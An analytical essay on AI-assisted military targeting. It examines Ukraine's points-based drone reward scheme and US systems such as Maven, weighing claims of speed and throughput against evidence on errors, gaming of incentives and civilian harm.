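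Companies can also advertise a good combat record. Bienvenue, Kelton and colleagues (2025), in *Private Tech Companies, the State, and the New Character of War*, warn that when a firm's market value depends on its perceived success in war, its incentives may diverge from the state's. For instance, a manufacturer ranked by hits gains more from many easy targets than from a few difficult ones.

DELTA pools results from different units and weapons, which gives commanders a wider view. In early 2026 a module called Mission Control replaced two paper forms, and crews now record how their missions performed directly in the system (Ministry of Defence of Ukraine's *The DELTA combat system records more than 6,600 enemy targets hit*). If crews also record failed flights, the module could supply the missing data on them. Janes reports that Brave1 also ranks units and studies the best performers. According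 to The Insider, the ministry opened a Defence AI Center in March 2026 whose tasks include analysing combat data and forecasting enemy actions. These official accounts describe how past attacks should inform later ones, but they give no success rates from before and after a change of plan.

Comparing methods is harder than it looks. In this invented example, staff compare two ways of flying a mission:

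| | Method A | Method B |
|---|---|---|
| Clear weather | 56 hits in 80 missions (70%) | 16 hits in 20 missions (80%) |
| Bad weather | 4 hits in 20 missions (20%) | 24 hits in 80 missions (30%) |
| All missions | 60 hits in 100 missions (60%) | 40 hits in 100 missions (40%) |

Method B does better in both kinds of weather. Method A looks better overall only because crews mostly used it on clear days, an effect statisticians call Simpson's paradox. Planners who read only the bottom row would choose the worse method. Recording the weather solves the problem here, but crews also differ in skill, and the database may not record skill.

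### Steering units with prices

In mid-2025, the BBC's *Kill Russian soldiers, win points* listed 40 points for destroying a tank, 20 for damaging one, and up to 50 for a multiple rocket launcher. Officials have changed the point values several times. The table combines the BBC's figures with later ones from The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025), The Washington Post and Euromaidan Press.

| Period | Infantryman | Drone pilot | Tank |
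|---|---|---|---|
| Before mid-2025 | 2 | Unknown | Unknown |
| Mid-2025 | 6 | Unknown | 40 |
| August 2025 | Unknown | 25 | 8 |
| Autumn 2025 | 12 | Unknown | Unknown |
| 2026 | Secret | Twice an infantryman | Secret |

Suppose a drone has a 50% chance of killing or seriously wounding a soldier and a 10% chance of destroying a tank. At the mid-2025 point values, a flight against a soldier earns 3 points on average and a flight against a tank earns 4. If a tank is worth 8 points, the average for a flight against one falls to 0.8. A crew trying to maximize its points would then switch from tanks to infantry without an order.

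Capturing a soldier earns ten times as many points as killing one, according to Digital State UA's *Drone Bonus Program*, partly because Ukraine can exchange prisoners. Before the 2026 rule for drone pilots, a pilot was already worth 25 points, about twice the 12 for an infantryman, so the rule may have changed less than headlines about doubled rewards suggest.

In March 2026 the ministry also extended the e-Points system to snipers, army aviation and the mobile teams that shoot down drones, and introduced a multiplier for innovative uses of unmanned systems (Ministry of Defence of Ukraine's *Updated e-Points system*).

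Ukraine's Ministry of Defence says that higher rewards for hitting personnel brought "measurable improvements". Its *Over 181,000 drones, UGVs, EW systems, and other equipment were supplied* (2026) reports a record 35,300 Russian soldiers killed or seriously wounded in March, compared with about 18,000 in September 2025, when the ministry doubled the reward. But the number had already doubled between October 2024 and September 2025. The scheme also grew from 95 drone units in August 2025 to 400 that autumn, according to The Guardian's *Ukrainian computer game-style drone attack system goes ‘viral’*, and more units would produce more claims whatever the reward. To isolate the effect, the ministry could raise a reward for some units a month before the others and compare them.

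Testimony from the front partly supports the ministry's view. In *Ukraine ‘E-Points’ System Steers Units Toward More Strategic Targets* (2026), Zhluktenko, who analyzes lessons learned for a Ukrainian unit, says the scheme is "not perfect" but leads soldiers to pursue targets that fit the general staff's strategy instead of the easiest ones to reach.

### False claims and unpaid work

When people are rewarded according to a measure, they have a reason to improve it by any available means. The best-documented case in Ukraine is from December 2024, when one brigade reported more destroyed targets than the country's best-known drone units. Neighbouring units doubted the count. Butusov found in *Destruction rating* that the brigade had performed well, but had also counted one dead soldier several times, claimed to have destroyed two four-man assault groups when its videos did not show this, and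 listed an undamaged armoured vehicle as destroyed. Officials deducted 300 points.

Butusov blamed looser checks within the brigade and confusion in Kyiv over who was in charge of the verifiers. Officials then let neighbouring units check each other's claims. These units know the area and have a reason to object, but they also see what their rivals are earning. Butusov warned of competition for targets and proposed separate rankings for units that fight in one area and units that move between several.

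A soldier named Dymytro told the BBC that units spent too much time trying to claim each other's hits, and that some attacked vehicles that were already disabled to earn more points. A second strike can be useful, since the enemy may tow a damaged tank away and repair it. Dymytro's complaint and Butusov's investigation show that these problems occur, but not how often.

Another risk is that units neglect work that earns no points. A critic quoted in dev.ua's *It reminds me of football in the yard* compared the scheme to a game in which whoever gets the ball runs for the goal without thinking to pass. Officials have responded by awarding points for more supporting work. In September 2025 they added deliveries by ground robots, according to dev.ua (2025), and units can now also earn points for reconnaissance, laying mines and evacuation.

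The scheme works for tasks with countable results. Under the published categories, a crew gets no reward for deciding not to strike a farmhouse after seeing a family there. The Lieber Institute's *Ready Soldier One* notes that reports on the scheme don't specify whether units must submit all their footage. The archive could help investigators examine unlawful attacks, but units that can choose what to submit might leave out questionable strikes. Those strikes most need review, and commanders would then learn less from them than from others.

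Points can also concentrate equipment. "The more you destroy, the more you receive," Brave1's head, Andrii Hrytseniuk, told The Washington Post. Janes reports that one special operations centre of the Security Service received 101,074 of the 914,101 points awarded in May, or 11%. A unit can earn more because its crews are skilled, which is a good reason to give it more drones, but also because it serves where there are more targets. The drones it buys then help it earn still more. This loop resembles the one that kept sending patrols back to the neighbourhood with the most recorded crime.

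The ministry's best answer is that these deliveries come on top of central supply, so a unit with few points still receives drones. According to h.ua, only one in five drones the procurement agency bought went through its ordering system. Fedorov told the BBC that the scheme was mainly about good data and the efficient use of limited resources, and that "the foundation is always military strategy". Soldiers from more than a dozen units gave the BBC mixed views. Some said the points helped them replace lost equipment and motivated exhausted crews, while Dymytro objected to turning even death into profit. Butusov, who exposed the false claims, still supports the ranking because commanders need verified results and the checks found the errors.

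### When the enemy adapts

Russian forces responded to the drones by pulling equipment back from the front and sending small groups forward on foot or on motorbikes. Hrytseniuk gives this as the reason for raising the reward for infantry. The shift also makes the records harder to interpret, because if hits on tanks fall by half, the drones may have become less effective or there may be fewer tanks within reach.

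Old results can make a method look better than it now is, but discarding them leaves staff with less data. Suppose a method succeeds in 60% of missions in May and June, then in only 20% in July because the enemy has found a counter. With equal numbers of missions each month, the three-month average is 47%, more than twice the current rate. Using July alone gives the right answer on average, but if crews flew only 25 missions that month, the sampling error is about 16 percentage points either way.

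The Insider reports that Ukraine raised its interception rate for Shahed drones from 83% to 91% in six months. Russia also has faster, jet-powered models, the Geran-4 and Geran-5. If a fifth of the arriving drones were jet-powered and Ukraine stopped only half of those (both figures are invented), the overall rate would fall back to 83%, even if crews still stopped 91% of the older type. In early December 2026 the ministry began to award five times as many points for destroying a jet-powered drone as for an ordinary Shahed, to encourage units to use fast interceptor drones and automatic turrets (Finance.ua's *Військові отримуватимуть єБали за знищення реактивних «шахедів»*).

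### How fast each loop runs

A new price can influence crews as soon as they hear of it. Buying different equipment takes longer, and changing a model or an interface takes longer still unless the data and engineers are already in place.

| Loop | Reported time | What it can change | What it may miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ukrainian purchases | About 8 days from stock, six weeks for pre-orders | Which products a unit uses | Why a product failed |
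| US Navy retraining of mine-hunting models | A few days, down from six months | What the model recognises | Mines for which the Navy has no recordings |
| Engineers beside US soldiers on Maven | 90-day cycles | Confusing screens, missing features, poor models | Problems in units that no engineer visits |

The times in the table measure different things. The eight days start when a unit places an order, after it has earned its points and the verifiers have checked them. Unlike the Maven cycles, they include no development work. The Ukrainian loop therefore moves units from one existing product to another very quickly, but there is no comparable figure for how quickly it produces a better product.

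An engineer who watches a soldier struggle with a screen can ask what went wrong, but a manufacturer looking at a hit count cannot. Dashboards have the advantage of covering more units, and nearly 95% of Ukraine's drone units have joined the scheme. The two methods can work together. Palantir keeps a small team in Kyiv to adapt its software to front-line needs.

The purchasing loop also depends on officials noticing changes at the front and resetting prices. Fedorov resigned as defence minister in 2026, and an anonymous expert told The Insider that many of his projects relied on his personal contacts and ability to win support. The new price for jet drones suggests the ministry has kept adjusting the scheme without him.

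## Speed, volume and civilian harm across the whole chain

Officials and vendors mostly promote AI in the kill chain by its speed and the number of targets it can handle. These are the best-known US figures:

| Claim | Who made it | Conditions |
|---|---|---|
| About 20 people match a targeting cell of more than 2,000 | Probasco | Exercises, compared with the 2003 Iraq war |
| More than 1,000 targets struck in Iran in 24 hours | US military | First day of a long-planned campaign |
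| This was ten times what was possible before MSS | CSIS | No baseline given |
| More than 5,500 targets struck by 11 March 2026 | Admiral Cooper | The first 12 days of the war |
| Hours or days of work cut to seconds | Admiral Cooper | No specific process or software named |

All of them measure throughput, the amount of work a force does with a given staff or in a given time. A strike on an empty building adds as much to the total as a strike on a missile launcher, and the first-day total presumably includes the school at Minab.

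### Twenty people against two thousand

Probasco based the staffing comparison on interviews with soldiers, officials and contractors between June 2023 and February 2024, and on a development exercise her team attended. She writes that the 18th Airborne Corps matched the 2003 cell's performance, but does not specify whether she means targets per day, time per target or something else.

The 2003 cell worked in a real war, where coalition aircraft attacked 156 "time-sensitive" and 686 "dynamic" targets, according to Air Force Magazine (2003). The corps was practising, so its targets were not hiding among real civilians. The count of 20 people also leaves out the engineers at the 21 or more companies that helped build the software. These differences probably inflate the ratio, but even a tenth of the reported saving would be large.

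The comparison doesn't account for accuracy on either side. Government Executive's *Air Force assesses impact of Iraq campaign* (2003) notes that the Air Force's report on the invasion counted 29,199 munitions but did not assess the accuracy of any of the bombs.

### A thousand targets in a day

The first-day total for Iran comes from US military fact sheets and statements compiled in Defense One's *First 24 hours of Trump's war on Iran, by the numbers* (2026). The "tenfold" comparison is much less certain. Cooper said the first 24 hours were "nearly double the scale" of the first day of strikes on Iraq in 2003, according to an AFP report in Malay Mail (2026). He may have meant firepower, while CSIS may have meant the number of targets a staff could process. The 1991 air campaign against Iraq began with strikes on 150 targets, which would make the rise less than sevenfold.

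The first-day total is also a poor measure of how fast software can find targets, because it shows how quickly the force could work through a list it already had. General Caine said the operation followed "months, and in some cases, years" of planning and refinement against its target set, according to the U.S. Army's *Hegseth says 'Epic Fury' goals in Iran are 'laser-focused'*. The force had also assembled unusually large numbers of aircraft and missiles.

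The pace fell after that. The next table combines the first-day figure, Cooper's statements of 3 March and 11 March, and a White House count that Klare cites. The 11 March statement is from DefenseScoop's *Centcom commander touts use of AI in fight against Iran*.

| Period | Targets struck | Average per day |
|---|---|---|
| Day 1 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Days 2–4 | About 1,000 | 330 |
| Days 5–12 | About 3,500 | 440 |
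| Days 13–38 | About 7,500 | 290 |

The later rates are better evidence of whether staff could keep supplying targets, although they also depend on ammunition and on what commanders wanted to strike.

Other statements use different units. Airwars' *Record pace of strikes in Iran bombing campaign* (2026) points out that one target can receive several strikes and one strike can use several bombs. Israel's military reported about 2,500 strikes and more than 5,000 bombs in the first days of the war, and Airwars conservatively estimated that these covered 2,000 targets. A comparison that switches from targets to bombs could therefore make one campaign look more than twice as intense.

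The claims about time also refer to different tasks. The reported cut from hours to minutes is for preparing target lists, while Cooper's "seconds" is for unnamed "processes". Sifting data in seconds does not shorten a legal review or a missile's flight.

### How errors accumulate

At a constant error rate, ten times as many targets means ten times as many errors. If detecting an object, locating it, tracking it, writing its target record and choosing a weapon are five independent stages, each right 95% of the time, about 226 of 1,000 targets would have at least one error.

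| Each stage right | All five right | Targets with an error, out of 100 | Out of 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 59% | 41 | 410 |
| 95% | 77% | 23 | 226 |
| 99% | 95% | 5 | 49 |
| 99.5% | 98% | 2 | 25 |

A force that went from 100 targets a day to 1,000 would therefore have to improve every stage from 95% to about 99.5% to keep the number of faulty targets roughly the same. These percentages are invented, and many of the errors would be harmless, such as a track that starts a few seconds late, so the figure of 226 is not an estimate of wrong strikes.

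Later checks catch some of the 226 errors. At the catch rates in the earlier example, a reviewer with independent evidence would miss about 90 of them, while one who sees only the same bad record would miss about 203.

Shared data can also make errors coincide. In the extreme case, one bad database causes all five stages to fail on the same 50 targets. Fewer targets then contain an error than if the stages failed on different ones, but comparing the stages' outputs won't expose the mistake because they match on all 50.

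An error in damage assessment at the end of the chain can affect target selection at the start. Klare writes that after an attack, MSS can review damage assessments and produce new target lists within minutes. If an assessment wrongly describes a building as still functional, the building can go back on the list before anyone has taken a better picture.

### Target counts and civilian deaths

The number of targets does not by itself predict civilian deaths. The following table uses figures from Airwars, which combine the militaries' declared targets with Airwars' own counts of deaths.

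| Campaign | Targets per day | Civilians killed | Deaths per 100 targets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Israel in Gaza, first weeks, 2023 | About 480 | More than 6,000 in a month | About 40 |
| Israel in Lebanon, first day of escalation, September 2024 | 1,600 | At least 271 | 17 |
| Israel in Iran, June 2025 | 75 | More than 200 | 22 |
| United States in Yemen, 2025 | Just under 20 | At least 258 | 26 |

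(The Gaza ratio assumes that the pace of the first 23 days held for the month.)

The slowest campaign killed more civilians per target than the fastest day. Airwars lists population density, the type of target, the rules of engagement and the quality of intelligence among the other factors that affect civilian harm. A few strikes can also account for most of a campaign's civilian deaths. The Pentagon has accepted that two attacks in Yemen killed more than 140 civilians, according to Airwars' *The U.S. accepts killing more than 140 civilians in just two strikes* (2026). That is more than half of the campaign's minimum toll. Researchers need to compare strikes in similar places under similar rules to isolate the effect of software.

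### Somalia before and after Maven

*Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026), an Airwars investigation published with The Intercept, is the most direct public attempt to measure Maven's effect on civilians. It compares alleged US strikes in Somalia in the two years before and after December 2017, when, according to Manson's book, Maven's computer vision arrived at Baledogle airbase. Bot Mutiny's *Project Maven Somalia Civilian Deaths Rose, Airwars Data* (2026) summarises the counts, from which deaths per strike can be calculated.

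| | Two years before | Two years after |
|---|---|---|
| Strikes attributed to US forces | 64 | 153 |
| Minimum civilians killed | 25 | 79 |
| Deaths per strike | 0.39 | 0.52 |
| Strikes with reported civilian harm | About 1 in 7 | More than 1 in 5 |

Shabibi concludes there is no evidence that Maven reduced harm or made targeting more accurate. He also acknowledges other causes and says AI's role is nearly impossible to establish without knowing which strikes used it.

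Most of the increase in deaths came from the larger number of strikes. At the earlier rate of 0.39 deaths per strike, 153 strikes would have killed about 60 people, 35 more than in the earlier period. The rise in deaths per strike accounts for the other 19 of the 54 additional deaths.

If 9 of the 64 earlier strikes and 32 of the 153 later ones harmed civilians, the rate rose by about seven percentage points, with a margin of error of about 11 points either way. Chance alone could therefore explain the rise.

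The rules for strikes also changed shortly before Maven arrived, when President Trump designated part of Somalia an "area of active hostilities". Strikes had previously required near certainty that the target was present and that no civilians would be harmed. The administration loosened those rules, let lower-level commanders approve strikes, and used more private contractors. Each change could have increased the number of strikes or the harm from each one, even without AI.

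Later strike counts suggest that presidential policy matters more than the availability of software. According to figures that Common Dreams quotes, US forces carried out 63 strikes in Somalia in 2019 and 51 in all four years of Biden's presidency, although Maven was more developed by then. After Trump returned to office, the number rose to a record 106 in 2026 by early December (DeCamp (2026), in *US Announces Two More Airstrikes in Somalia*). Maven may still have made a high pace easier to sustain.

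Nobody outside the military knows how many of the 153 strikes used Maven. If it supported 30 of them and doubled the share of those 30 that harmed civilians, from 1 in 7 to 2 in 7, it would account for only about four more harmful strikes. Maven may also have had little influence in the early months, because special operators at first disconnected the algorithms. It could even have prevented some deaths while looser rules caused more.

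Casualty counts for strikes before 2019 may not be comparable with later ones. The Bureau of Investigative Journalism originally gathered much of the information on the earlier strikes, according to Airwars' *US Forces in Somalia*. If Airwars searched local reports more thoroughly after that, the later count would rise even if the real harm did not. Other forces may also have carried out some of the alleged strikes, since US Africa Command has not confirmed them all.

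Official figures are a poor substitute. In 2020 the command acknowledged two civilian deaths in Somalia since 2007, while Airwars estimated 71 to 139 (The Intercept's *New Data Shows the U.S. Military Is Severely Undercounting Civilian Casualties* (2020)). Airwars later estimated 91 to 167, while the US has confirmed five. The command stopped publishing casualty estimates and assessments of civilian harm in 2025, so outsiders have even less information about the current campaign.

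A stronger study would compare strikes with and without Maven in the same months and under the same rules. The Pentagon has the records for this comparison. Researchers could also look for a country where the rules loosened at the same time but Maven was not yet in use.

### The case that the software protects civilians

Supporters argue that better information prevents the mistakes that kill civilians. Probasco describes the manual process as full of inefficiencies and potential errors, from collecting data to granting permission. Software can transfer coordinates without anyone retyping them and show nearby civilians on the same screen as the target. If staff spend less time gathering data, they can spend more looking for reasons not to strike. A force with many lawful targets can also choose those farther from homes.

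CSIS and CSET mostly present evidence about speed and staffing. CSIS argues that MSS preserves rigour because people validate the AI's labels, and CSET expects similar tools to preserve quality and human judgement in supply and air planning. Neither compares civilian harm with and without the software. The changes to MSS after Minab may reduce harm, but the military has not published results.

The Pentagon did not respond in Shabibi's article, but Palantir did. According to Bot Mutiny, a Palantir spokesperson called Maven's technology "critical" to deterrence and to "the protection of civilians in the case of war". The statement includes no data. General Stephen Townsend, who later led Africa Command, criticised Airwars in 2017, when he commanded the coalition against Islamic State. He wrote that its assertions were "often unsupported by fact" and that the coalition assessed every allegation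 in detail, according to Somaliland Current's reprint of The Intercept's 2020 article. His criticism concerns casualty counts in Iraq and Syria, not Maven's effect in Somalia.

Better detection can also put more people at risk. During the 2019 raid on the Islamic State leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi, Maven detected a vehicle near the Syrian village of Barisha that human observers had missed. Shabibi reports that the ground commander then called in an attack, which killed two men and blew off the right arm of a third, Barakat. Barakat said they were farm workers on their way home. The US military rejected his claim of harm and never released the results of a second review. If his account is right, the software correctly found a vehicle that people then misjudged as a threat. They might not have attacked it without the detection.

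Much of the dispute depends on whether one counts harm per strike or in total. Suppose software halves the share of wrong strikes from 10% to 5%. If a force still carries out 100 strikes, the number of wrong ones falls from ten to five, but if it expands to 1,000 strikes, the number rises to 50. Total harm falls only if the number of strikes less than doubles. In Somalia, where strikes rose by a factor of 2.4, Maven would have had to cut deaths per strike by 58% to keep total deaths level.

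More strikes could still save lives if they ended a war sooner or stopped attacks on civilians elsewhere. Officials who claim this would have to show that the extra strikes had one of these effects, which is harder than counting strikes.

Palantir says the military remains responsible for these choices. Its UK head, Louis Mosley, told the BBC in an interview republished by MyJoyOnline that Maven is only meant as a guide. But Hudson (2026) argues in *America's AI War Has No Civilian Stop Rule* that the Pentagon has no rule that forces a pause, an independent audit and a public account after grave civilian harm. At the Iran campaign's average of about 340 targets a day, staff would process roughly 2,400 in a week while investigators looked for a fault. A complete halt could leave troops or cities exposed to attack, so pausing only targets from the same database or model might be more practical.

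### More targets, but for what?

A list of correctly identified, lawful targets can still be a poor plan for winning a war. *A Digitized, Efficient Model of War* (Barrett-Taylor and Wilde, 2025) distinguishes efficiency (saving time and labour) from efficacy (achieving the war's aim). It compares efficiency without efficacy to a watch that measures fractions of a second but is set three hours wrong.

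Barrett-Taylor and Wilde argue that a targeting system represents the enemy through what sensors can measure. It can show where a unit is, but not why its members fight or what would make them stop. Staff then improve what they can count, and information that doesn't fit the system loses influence. In Iraq and Afghanistan, US forces deployed Human Terrain Teams to gather cultural knowledge. Barrett-Taylor and Wilde argue that commanders set this work aside as the campaigns came to rely mainly on remote surveillance and targeting.

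Efficient targeting has sometimes failed to produce the intended result. During the Vietnam War, US forces used computers to process signals from sensors in the jungles of Laos so they could attack North Vietnamese supply lines. The project was costly and at best mildly successful, and the enemy easily fooled the sensors. In 2003, precision strikes failed to kill Iraq's senior leaders but killed more than 100 bystanders. Years of large-scale targeting in Afghanistan did not prevent the Taliban from retaking the country.

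These cases show that a force can strike many targets and still fail, but they do not show that the targeting caused the failure. The wars also had political causes that better target selection could not have fixed. Barrett-Taylor and Wilde do not compare these cases with similar campaigns in which commanders chose fewer targets more deliberately.

In Iran, the US military published some measures of effect. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth named the aims as destroying the missile threat, destroying the navy and preventing nuclear weapons. On 10 March, Caine said that Iranian drone attacks had fallen by 83% and ballistic missile attacks by 90% since the war began, DefenseScoop reports. These figures measure progress toward the first aim much better than a count of targets does, although attacks might also have fallen because Iran was saving missiles. Nobody has separated the contribution of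 MSS from that of the aircraft and weapons.

The next day, Trump reportedly told Axios that there was "practically nothing left to target". The official total was then about 5,500, and by day 38 it had passed 13,000. Crews may have found hidden launchers, or commanders may have widened the definition of a worthwhile target. In Gaza, Israel's air force had previously run out of targets of military value, and Gospel helped remove that limit. When a staff can always produce more targets, it no longer has to stop for lack of them, so someone has to ask what more strikes would achieve.
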